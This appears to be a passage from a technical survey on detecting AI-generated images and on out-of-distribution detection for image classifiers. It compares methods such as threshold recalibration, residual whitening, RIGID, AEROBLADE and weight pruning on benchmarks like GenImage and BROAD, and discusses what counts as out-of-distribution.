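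A detector can also withhold its answer when its uncertainty is high. In *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and combined several estimates of its uncertainty into one score. This in effect applies OOD detection to the forensic detector itself. On unseen generators, including BigGAN, the system withheld about 70% of its wrong answers, but it also withheld some correct ones on newer generators.

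### Moving the threshold

When detectors make mistakes on unseen generators, they mostly classify generated images as real. Yang and colleagues propose a simple correction, which is to shift the decision threshold. A forensic detector computes a logit $f(x)$ and flags the image if it is above zero. Suppose that photographs have logits around −6 and images from familiar generators have logits around 6. A new generator that leaves weaker traces might produce images with logits around −2. The detector would miss nearly all of these images, but a threshold of −4 would separate them from photographs.

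In theory, the ideal correction depends on how much more likely the image is under the new generator than under the old one:

$$\Delta(x) = \ln \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x \mid \text{generated})}{P_{\text{old}}(x \mid \text{generated})} + c$$

The constant $c$ accounts for a change in how common generated images are. Yang and colleagues assume that the first term is also roughly constant, so a single new threshold $\alpha$ is enough. When labels are available, they use 100 test images to estimate the distribution of logits for real and generated images, then choose the $\alpha$ that causes the fewest errors.

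Without labels, they look for the point around which all the logits balance:

$$\int (z - \alpha)\, p(z)\, dz = 0$$

In this basic form, $\alpha$ is the average logit, although the full method also adjusts for images on which the detector is unsure. The average lies between the logits of the photographs and those of the generated images only if the two groups are of similar size. If one picture in a hundred were generated, the average would lie among the logits of the photographs, and the basic method would flag a large share of the photographs as generated.

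For some detectors, the threshold was the main problem. Recalibrating it with labels raised RINE's average accuracy across GenImage's eight generators from 81.8% to 97.9%, so RINE's logits already separated most generated images from photographs. Recalibration didn't help CNNSpot, which was trained on Stable Diffusion, detect BigGAN's images. After recalibration without labels, its accuracy on a balanced test was 38.1%, which means it flagged photographs as generated about 24 percentage points more often than BigGAN's images.

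Compression can also shift the logits or destroy the information in them. Yang and colleagues tested this on AIGCDetectBenchmark, which covers 16 generators, using detectors trained on ProGAN. Light JPEG compression (quality 90) lowered CNNSpot's average accuracy from 70.8% to 63.2%, and recalibration with labels raised it to 77.4%. The accuracy of LGrad, which converts images into gradients before classifying them, fell from 77.5% to 50.0%, and recalibration raised it only to 56.3%.

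### Whitening the residual

Another approach removes generator-specific traces before training the detector. *Out-of-Distribution AI-Generated Image Detection with Zero-Phase Deconvolution for Residual Whitening* (Pilavcı, Mallet and colleagues, 2026) starts from the noise residual $R$, in which neighbouring pixels are usually correlated. The form of this correlation differs between generators, so a detector that learns one form may fail on another.

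Their program cuts the residual of each image into overlapping patches of 32 by 32 pixels and computes the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the pixel values in these patches. It then takes the central column of $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, arranges it as a 32-by-32 filter $w$, and applies the filter to the residual:

$$\tilde R = R * w$$

This step, called whitening, removes most of the correlation between neighbouring pixels. The program computes the filter from the image itself, so it needs no information about the image's source.

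Pilavcı and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 600 photographs and 600 images from one of the nine generators in Synthbuster, then tested it on the other eight. They repeated this for each generator. All nine are diffusion models, including four versions of Stable Diffusion. Training on whitened residuals instead of ordinary pixels raised average accuracy on unseen generators by 12.6 percentage points, while residuals without whitening raised it by only 3.7. With whitening, the network trained on DALL-E 2 images improved by 31.8 points. Results for Glide and Adobe Firefly remained poor, and their residuals still differed clearly from those of the other generators after whitening.

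Synthbuster contains no GAN images, so the gain from whitening may not extend to BigGAN. BigGAN's repeating pattern is a correlation between nearby pixels, and whitening could weaken this pattern, which is the best evidence that its images are generated. The Synthbuster images are also uncompressed, whereas JPEG compression introduces correlations of its own.

### Learning from photographs alone

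A detector that never sees a generated image can't specialise in one generator. Bi and colleagues reduced each residual's spectrum to 64 numbers by setting weak frequencies to zero, squaring the rest and sampling the result on an 8 by 8 grid. They then fitted a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training examples. With $F$ as the 64 numbers for a new image and $F_i$ those for training photograph $i$, the detector flags the image if

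$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, K(F, F_i) < \rho$$

The function $K$ measures similarity, and fitting determines the weights $\alpha_i$ and the threshold $\rho$.

With 800 training photographs, the detector classified 84% of images correctly in the BigGAN test and 74% in the Stable Diffusion test. These figures depend on the denoising network that produces the residual. With Restormer, an alternative network, accuracy was 69% for BigGAN and 81% for Stable Diffusion, reversing the order of the two generators. With PNGAN, accuracy was 78% for BigGAN and 56% for Stable Diffusion.

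The choice of training photographs also matters, because a boundary fitted to one kind of photograph doesn't fit photographs in general. In a smaller test, accuracy on BigGAN was 83% when the training photographs covered varied subjects, but 72% with photographs from either of two other collections.

### Reaction to slight noise

RIGID turns the difference that He and colleagues observed in DINOv2 into a score. It computes the features $f$ of an image and of a copy with random noise $\delta$ added at strength $\sigma$, then compares the two:

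$$s_{\text{RIGID}}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(f(x),\, f(x + \sigma\delta)\big)$$

A high score means that the noise changed the features a lot. *Understanding and Improving Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detections with Vision Foundation Models* (2024) attributes the method's success to the encoder's training on so many real images that their features became stable under small changes. He and colleagues measured an AUROC of 93.9% for distinguishing BigGAN images from ImageNet photographs, compared with 83.2% for CNNSpot.

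Zhou and Wang reimplemented the method and varied the noise. They used 800 ImageNet photographs and 100 images from each of seven generators, all from a version of GenImage. Pixel values were between 0 and 1. The table gives the AUROC.

| Noise strength $\sigma$ | BigGAN | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.7% | 53.4% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 40.5% |
| 0.10 | 85.1% | 33.6% |
| 0.30 | 44.6% | 14.9% |

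With samples of this size, the AUROC of a useless score would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The AUROC of 53.4% is so close to 50% that it is consistent with guessing, but the values for Stable Diffusion are well below 50%. At a noise strength of 0.30, the average similarity between the original and noisy features was 0.65 for Stable Diffusion's images and 0.39 for photographs. The smoothness of decoded images would explain this difference if noise changes the features of smooth pictures less.

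The file formats did not cause the reversal. After Zhou and Wang re-saved all images at the same JPEG quality, the detector scored 90.1% on BigGAN and 40.0% on Stable Diffusion at a strength of 0.05. Someone who tested only on BigGAN's images could choose 0.05 and deploy a detector that does worse than guessing on Stable Diffusion.

### Reconstruction error

*AEROBLADE* (2024) uses the decoder's fingerprint. The method passes an image through the encoder $E_i$ and decoder $D_i$ of three latent diffusion models and measures how much each result differs from the original. The score is the negative of the smallest difference:

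$$s_{\text{AEROBLADE}}(x) = -\min_i\, d\big(x,\, D_i(E_i(x))\big)$$

The distance $d$ is LPIPS, which compares images by the features of a neural network instead of pixel by pixel. It has a minus sign because generated images are unusually easy to reproduce, so a small error suggests that an image was generated. The decoder with the smallest error also gives a clue to which model made the image.

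BigGAN has no such decoder, and the method largely fails on its images. Nie and colleagues report 86.8% accuracy on GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.5 images and 52.5% on its BigGAN images.

Resizing the images can hide this failure. Zhou and Wang measured an AUROC of 84.0% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 52.8% on BigGAN, using a single Stable Diffusion autoencoder and images at their original size. When they resized all images so that the shorter side had 512 pixels, the AUROC rose to 91.1% on BigGAN and fell to 80.7% on Stable Diffusion. GenImage's BigGAN images have a low resolution, so enlarging them probably makes them smooth and easy for any autoencoder to reproduce. If so, the detector is responding to their original size, and it might also classify a small photograph as generated if it were enlarged in the same way.

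Replacing VGG-16 as the network inside LPIPS with AlexNet, another standard choice, also lowered the AUROC on the resized Stable Diffusion images from 80.7% to 64.7%. On original-size images from all seven generators, JPEG compression at quality 50 lowered the VGG-16 version's AUROC from 78.5% to 69.4%.

Zhou and Wang averaged the standardised scores of RIGID and AEROBLADE, which have opposite weaknesses. The average did slightly worse than AEROBLADE's reconstruction score alone (82.9% against 83.5%, with matched file formats), because RIGID's score is reversed on Stable Diffusion images and cancels part of what the reconstruction score contributes.

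### Density among real photographs

Forte, the method by Ganguly and colleagues that uses CLIP, DINOv2 and ViT-MSN, looks at an image's neighbours in feature space. Let $x$ be the features of the image, $r_1, \dots, r_m$ those of the reference photographs, and $d_k$ the distance from a point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in its own set. The method computes four numbers:

| Measure | Value for the image |
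|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if $\lVert x - r_i \rVert \le d_k(r_i)$ for at least one photograph, otherwise 0 |
| Density | The number of photographs for which this is true, rescaled |
| Recall | The share of photographs with $\lVert x - r_i \rVert \le d_k(x)$ |
| Coverage | 1 if the nearest photograph is closer than $d_k(x)$, otherwise 0 |

If the sets are equally large, a new photograph should on average lie within the neighbour distance of about $k$ reference photographs, while an image in an empty region lies within none. A model fitted to the four values for held-out photographs then flags images with an unlikely combination of values.

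Ganguly and colleagues tested Forte on Stable Diffusion 2.0 images of single ImageNet classes. For golden retrievers generated from a prompt with the class name, Forte's AUROC was 98.3%, compared with 75.7% for a simpler density model on CLIP's features. For volleyballs, Forte's AUROC was above 97%. They also used Stable Diffusion to alter real photographs of golden retrievers. Forte's AUROC was 68.3% at a strength of 0.3, which keeps most of the original photograph, and 94.2% at 0.7. Their main experiments don't include BigGAN.

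A practical difficulty with recall and coverage is that an image's score depends on the rest of the batch, because both use $d_k(x)$, the distance from the image to its neighbours among the other test images. A single uploaded image has no such neighbours, and a generated image would score differently in a batch of near-duplicates than in a mixed batch.

Forte also responds to image differences other than generation. With all of ImageNet as the reference, its AUROC was 82.3% on photographs with added noise, blur and similar corruptions, and 93.6% on ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in styles such as drawings. Flagging these images may be reasonable for OOD detection, but flagging a corrupted photograph would be a false alarm in forensic use.

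### Forgetting

Nie and colleagues disturb the network instead of the image. They take a large DINOv2 model with 24 blocks and, in one layer of the sixteenth, set the 90% of weights closest to zero to exactly zero. The score compares the image's features before and after this damage:

$$s_{\text{forget}}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(f(x),\, f_{\text{pruned}}(x)\big)$$

Because DINOv2 learned mostly from photographs, generated images are rare inputs for it. Removing a network's small weights tends to harm its handling of rare inputs more than common ones, so the features of generated images should change more than those of photographs. The accompanying proof assumes this greater sensitivity rather than explaining it, so the support for the method is experimental.

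This version needs no training, although Nie and colleagues used some ProGAN images to choose its settings. They also trained a copy of the network to keep the original features for photographs and change them for generated images. The table shows the accuracy of both versions on GenImage beside that of other detectors in the same study.

| Detector | Trained on generated images | BigGAN | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
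|---|---|---|---|
| AEROBLADE | No | 52.5% | 86.8% |
| Forgetting, by removing weights | No | 87.3% | 79.6% |
| Forgetting, by training | Yes | 85.1% | 95.1% |
| UnivFD | Yes | 80.3% | 84.0% |
| AIDE | Yes | 66.9% | 99.8% |
| FatFormer | Yes | 55.8% | 99.9% |

Removing weights works on both generators without any training and is the best of the six methods on BigGAN, but its performance depends heavily on the encoder. In a test with nine generators, including BigGAN, the average AUROC was 74.0% with the smallest DINOv2 model, 92.2% with the large one and 88.1% with an even larger one.

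### Defects in small areas

Some recent generators leave defects only in parts of a picture, and averaging over the whole image dilutes them. The average can also reflect the subject more than the defects. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes*, trained a detector on real cats and generated dogs, then tested it on generated cats and real dogs. Its performance dropped sharply because it had largely learned to tell cats from dogs.

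Their own method keeps the parts separate. DINOv2 supplies features for 49 patches of the image, and a small trained network converts each patch's features into a vector that emphasises irregularities over content. Together these vectors form $Z(x)$. A Gaussian function measures the similarity of two images:

$$k(x, y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert Z(x) - Z(y) \rVert^2}{2\gamma^2}\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The score is the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two distributions, between the image and a set of $R$ reference photographs $x_r$. For a fixed reference set, only one term varies from image to image, so the ranking is the same as that of

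$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{R} \sum_r k(x_r, x)$$

The method treats an image as suspicious if few reference photographs have a similar set of patches. On an ImageNet test with nine generators, its average AUROC was 95.7%, compared with 90.1% for a detector that averages over the whole image. JPEG compression lowered the AUROC by up to 4.3 points, but blur and noise lowered it by about 14. Although the method compares images with photographs, its small network is also trained on generated images, so it could still be biased towards the traces of the generators used in training.

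### Results on newer images

GenImage dates from 2023, so results on it don't cover later generators. Newer benchmarks aim to cover them. *AI-GenBench* (2025) orders 36 generators by release date, training detectors on earlier ones and testing them on later ones. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) still treats Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the known generator on GenImage, but adds two test sets of images from recent models, AIGI-Holmes and AIGI-Now. Zhou and Wang had not yet extended their audit to Stable Diffusion XL or the FLUX models.

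Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on 32,750 frames from videos made with OpenSora, a generator whose output none of the detectors had been trained on. They found that several established detectors did much worse on these frames than on older images, while their own remained accurate.

Nie and colleagues ran 15 detectors on Chameleon, a set of real images and highly realistic generated ones, and accuracy was only 54% to 73%. AIDE, trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged 86.9% on GenImage but reached 61.1% on Chameleon. Removing weights from DINOv2 gave 81.8% on GenImage and 59.2% on Chameleon. Training on all of GenImage's generators raised AIDE's accuracy on Chameleon to just 63.9%, and that of the best detector, the trained version of forgetting, only from 71.2% to 72.9%.

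## Whether a generated image of a known class should be rejected

Suppose a detector flags a generated picture of a goldfish that the classifier has labelled "goldfish". A forensic detector would be right to flag it. Whether an OOD detector would be right depends on its purpose, and researchers have proposed three: to flag anything from another source, to flag only unknown classes, or to flag only what the classifier gets wrong. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) notes that a handful of studies count all covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, while others count them all as OOD.

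### Anything from another source

BROAD's main test counts every generated image as OOD, whether or not the classifier labels it correctly. Guille-Escuret and colleagues argue that as generative models spread, a system may need to tell synthetic images from authentic ones "independent of performance". This argument is strongest when images are used as evidence. If a nature survey counts species from volunteers' photographs, a generated picture of a rare bird creates a false record, and a correct label from the classifier makes that record more convincing.

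*MiraGe* (Shi, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes generated-image detection as a specialised branch of OOD detection that verifies authenticity, while OOD detection in general protects a model from unexpected inputs of any kind. It adds that generated images are OOD only for a model that did not train on them. Adding BigGAN's images to a classifier's training set would therefore make them in-distribution without making them more authentic, so the two tasks can require different decisions about the same image.

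A system that has to check authenticity is better off with a detector built for that purpose. One that Shi and colleagues trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 reached 96.5% accuracy on GenImage's BigGAN test, but it caught only 29.7% of the generated images in Chameleon, a set of highly realistic pictures.

### Only unknown classes

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, counts altered images of known classes as in-distribution because their labels are still on the classifier's list. For example, a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. By the same reasoning, flagging a generated image of a known class, such as goldfish, is a false alarm. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that a simple model of low-level image statistics can detect changes in appearance almost perfectly. Detecting these changes is therefore not evidence that a detector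 can recognise unfamiliar objects.

Testing only for new classes requires photographs that differ in class, but hardly in appearance, from those of the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD for this, with 31,807 images of 637 classes from the full ImageNet collection. They removed every class that contains, or belongs to, a standard class. They also removed classes that people can't reliably tell apart by eye, such as viola and violin, and all organisms, because WordNet's categories for organisms overlap inconsistently.

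They then ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives average AUROCs for five of them. The renditions are drawings, sculptures and similar versions of known classes, and count as in-distribution. In the last column, the detector has to find every image the classifier gets wrong, including all images of new classes.

| Score | New classes against ImageNet photographs | New classes against renditions | Mistakes among ImageNet photographs and new classes |
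|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 48.0% | 86.9% |
| Maximum logit | 80.5% | 40.4% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 38.9% | 83.1% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 35.9% | 82.5% |
| ReAct | 63.4% | 35.0% | 65.7% |

On new classes, the best of the nine detectors beat MSP by 0.9 percentage points. On OpenImage-O, a set of new classes from a different photo collection, the largest gain over MSP was 5.5 points. Much of the apparent progress since MSP may therefore come from detecting differences in appearance.

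The second column is below 50% for every score. Energy ranks a rendition of a known class as less familiar than a photograph of a new class in 61% of pairs, so a threshold that catches most photographs of new classes would reject an even larger share of the renditions. Stable Diffusion's images could cause similar false alarms, but BigGAN's mostly would not, because these scores tend to rank them as more normal than photographs. An AUROC of 41.4% on BigGAN is therefore not a problem for someone who only wants to find new classes.

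### What the classifier gets wrong

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose detecting whatever the deployed model can't predict correctly, regardless of the cause. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) gives this idea a formal definition. With $f(x)$ as the classifier's answer and $\Omega(x)$ as the correct one, the classifier's scope is

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

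A perfect monitor outputs 0 for images inside the scope and 1 for all others. The generated goldfish is inside the scope, but images of new classes are always outside it because no label on the list is correct for them. The practical argument for this definition is that wrong answers cause harm whatever kind of shift produced them.

Which generated images should be rejected depends on which ones the classifier mislabels. Of BROAD's Stable Diffusion images, the ViT labels 55.8% correctly and the ResNet-50 47.4%, so at least 8 in 100 should be accepted with the ViT but rejected with the ResNet-50.

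A drawback is that "out-of-distribution" loses its ordinary meaning. The ResNet-50 mislabels about 26% of ImageNet validation photographs, and all of these would count as OOD even though they come from the same source as the training data. Yang and colleagues' term, "failure detection", is more accurate.

The choice of aim can change which detector looks better on the same images. In the table above, the maximum logit beats MSP by 0.7 points at finding new classes but loses by 2.8 points at finding mistakes. Yang and colleagues traced this to misclassified ImageNet photographs. The two scores rank new classes almost identically, but the maximum logit ranks more of the misclassified photographs as familiar, so it does better when those photographs count as in-distribution and worse when they count as failures.

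### The cost of rejecting every generated image

BROAD's accuracy figures show what the ResNet-50 would lose and gain if a perfect forensic detector rejected every generated image. The last row shows the effect of rejecting ordinary photographs instead.

| Rejected images | Correct answers lost per 100 | Errors avoided per 100 | Correct answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 88.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |
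| Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.4 | 52.6 | 0.9 |
| ImageNet photographs | 74.2 | 25.8 | 2.9 |

The last column also gives the break-even point. Rejecting all of BigGAN's images is worthwhile only if an error does more than 7.8 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. For Stable Diffusion's images, the ratio is 0.9. If an error is five times as bad as a correct answer is good, the operator should accept all of BigGAN's images and reject all of Stable Diffusion's. The same operator should even reject all ordinary photographs if there is no way to pick out the doubtful ones, since the ResNet-50 makes more than twice as many errors on them as on BigGAN's images.

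The 53 errors on Stable Diffusion's images are of several kinds because some prompts produce the wrong object. A new-class detector and a failure detector should both flag a portrait of the musician Drake, but only the failure detector should flag a mislabelled empty plate. Neither should flag the wrong kind of crane if the classifier's label fits the picture. BROAD doesn't report how many errors there are of each kind.

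### How a perfect detector would score

BROAD's main test can make a perfect failure detector look worse than guessing. Because the perfect monitor outputs only 0 or 1, its AUROC depends only on the classifier's accuracy on photographs, $a_{\text{in}}$, and on generated images, $a_{\text{gen}}$:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_{\text{in}} - a_{\text{gen}}}{2}$$

The table compares perfect detectors for the three aims with the results that Guille-Escuret and colleagues measured for MSP with the ResNet-50.

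| Detector | BigGAN | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect at flagging other sources | 100% | 100% |
| Perfect at flagging new classes, if every image shows a known class | 50% | 50% |
| Perfect at flagging the ResNet-50's mistakes | 42.8% | 63.4% |
| MSP, measured | 41.4% | 69.8% |

MSP's AUROC of 41.4% on BigGAN is poor for detecting images from other sources, but close to what a perfect failure detector would get. This doesn't prove that MSP finds the mistakes among BigGAN's images, since many rankings produce the same AUROC. The calculation also assumes that the classifier misclassifies the usual share of BROAD's clean photographs. If BROAD kept only correctly classified photographs, the perfect failure detector would score 55.7% on BigGAN and 76.3% on Stable Diffusion.

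Conversely, in an even mixture of photographs and BigGAN images, a perfect detector of generated images would have an AUROC of only 38.1% at finding the ResNet-50's mistakes, because most of the mistakes are on photographs.

### The missing test

Guille-Escuret and colleagues saw no clear motivation for testing error detection on generated images. They are right if the aim is to check whether an image is authentic, since the classifier's label then doesn't matter. But they also present OOD detection as a protection against inputs that make a system perform badly, and the ResNet-50 mislabels 53% of Stable Diffusion's images. They did test error detection on photographs with extreme brightness, and the ResNet-50 mislabels fewer of those (44%).

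MSP distinguishes all of those bright photographs from clean ones with an AUROC of 70.3%. The AUROC rises to 92.8% when the comparison is limited to misclassified bright photographs and correctly classified clean ones.

The published figures can't show whether the same is true of Stable Diffusion's images. MSP's AUROC is a weighted average over correctly and incorrectly labelled images:

$$69.8\% = 0.474\,A_{\text{correct}} + 0.526\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

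If every mislabelled image had a higher OOD score than every photograph, $A_{\text{correct}}$ would be 36.3%, and MSP would mostly accept correct answers. If mislabelling made no difference to the score, $A_{\text{correct}}$ would be 69.8%, and MSP would reject right and wrong answers equally often. The test requires the true class of each image, which a prompt doesn't guarantee, and this would have been a stronger reason for omitting it.

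Guille-Escuret and colleagues conclude from the results on corruptions and attacks that detecting shifted images and detecting errors go together, so there may be no need to sacrifice one for the other. Their ResNet-50 results show that this doesn't hold for generated images.

| Score | BigGAN | Stable Diffusion 2 | New classes | Mistakes on ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 75.7% | 55.5% | 75.5% | 58.1% |
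| Mahalanobis, all layers | 40.7% | 81.1% | 72.7% | 54.7% |
| ViM | 32.5% | 74.1% | 81.6% | 73.7% |
| MSP | 41.4% | 69.8% | 67.3% | 86.3% |

Of BROAD's 17 scores, GradNorm is the best at detecting BigGAN images, the all-layer Mahalanobis distance is the best at detecting Stable Diffusion images, and ViM is the best at detecting new classes. MSP is practically tied for first at finding the classifier's mistakes, a task on which the two best scores for generated images do only slightly better than guessing.

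### Opposite labels for the same kind of image

Outside BROAD, researchers have used BigGAN's images as examples of what a classifier should accept. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2023), in *SIO*, added them to the training set as in-distribution data and minimised a weighted sum of the losses on real and generated images:

$$\alpha\, E_{\text{real}}[L] + (1-\alpha)\, E_{\text{generated}}[L]$$

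They generated 10,000 images per class and set $\alpha$ to 0.9, so that one training image in ten was generated. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on two subsets of ImageNet, one with ten broad classes and one with 100 kinds of dog. They then tested about a dozen detectors on photographs of other objects (near) and on textures and digits (far). The table shows the averages before and after adding generated images.

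| Known classes | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten broad classes | 85.4% → 87.5% | 91.8% → 93.6% | 90.0% → 91.8% |
| 100 kinds of dog | 97.1% → 97.3% | 97.6% → 98.0% | 75.4% → 75.3% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that more varied training images make a classifier rely less on accidental cues that unknown objects can also have. In support of this, detection on CIFAR-10 generally improved as they added more distinct generated images while keeping the share of generated images in each batch fixed. That share had to stay moderate, since training on about 95% generated images gave worse results than training on photographs alone.

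They also chose ImageNet classes that BigGAN generates plausibly, avoiding classes such as tench, a fish that often appears in someone's hands in ImageNet's photographs. Their OOD test sets contained no generated images. A classifier trained this way would probably accept BigGAN's images even more readily. That is an improvement if those images count as in-distribution, but a defect by BROAD's standard.

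Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make both inlier and outlier training images. They first trained an image encoder to match photographs of each class with the text vector of the class name. To make outliers, they took photographs at the edge of a class (those far from their $k$-th nearest neighbour), added random noise to their features, and kept the noisy features farthest from the training data. Stable Diffusion then generated images from these features instead of from the class name.

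Du and colleagues generated 1,000 outliers for each of 100 ImageNet classes and trained a ResNet-34 to separate them from photographs. Its average FPR95 on four sets of photographs of new classes was 38.8%, compared with 48.7% for the energy score on an ordinary classifier. Since only the outliers were generated, the classifier could have learned partly to separate generated images from photographs. That can't fully explain the lower FPR95, because the new classes were also shown in photographs. But the classifier might also reject generated images of known classes, which Du and colleagues didn't test.

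For in-distribution data, they instead started from typical photographs, added little noise and kept the original label. Adding these images to the training set raised accuracy from 87.3% to 88.5%, compared with 87.7% for images generated from the simple prompt "A high-quality photo of a [class]". BROAD uses almost the same prompt but counts the resulting images as OOD.

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, label generated images by their content. Their "shifted" images look different from the training photographs but keep their class, while their "near OoD" images look similar but show no known class. To estimate whether an image shows a known class, they measure how much $T$ classifiers disagree:

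$$I(x) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the prediction of classifier $t$, $\bar p$ is the average prediction, and $H$ is entropy. If two classifiers each assign probability 1 to a different class, $I$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If both assign probability 0.5 to each of the same two classes, $I$ is zero, because their predictions are uncertain but identical.

For the near set, Mukhoti and colleagues trained a BigGAN to increase this disagreement while keeping its images visually close to photographs. These images contain fragments of known objects in the wrong order. For the shifted set, they trained a GAN to change the appearance of photographs while keeping the disagreement low.

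They also judge classifiers differently on the two sets. A classifier should detect the near images. Using a ViT's top probability to do this gave an AUROC of 79.7%, compared with 88.1% on ImageNet-O. A classifier should label the shifted images correctly, with a confidence that matches its accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3.6% on ImageNet photographs and 26.2% on the shifted images. Part of the gap on the shifted images comes from the method, because training for low disagreement also favours images that make classifiers confident. The method also uses classifiers to determine what counts as a known class, so an unusual picture that a person would recognise could end up in the near set.

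### Uncertainty and distance as substitutes

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that detection scores don't measure whether an input is out-of-distribution. Some measure the classifier's uncertainty, and others measure distance in its feature space. For example, a classifier can be uncertain about an ambiguous ImageNet photograph and confident about a clean BigGAN image of a goldfish.

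Some of the resulting errors are irreducible, because no score computed from features can separate a generated image from a photograph with the same features. Li and colleagues found that combining features with logits, using larger models and more data, and training on outliers all fail to remove the mismatch. Generative models that estimate an image's probability also have limitations.

The criticism is most serious for detectors meant to find other sources or new classes. It matters less for failure detection, because uncertain predictions are more likely to be wrong, and MSP is still hard to outperform at that task. But as *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* points out, Averly and Chao's criterion exposes problems with existing methods but doesn't solve them. A monitor in use still has to assess whether a prediction is correct without knowing the true label.
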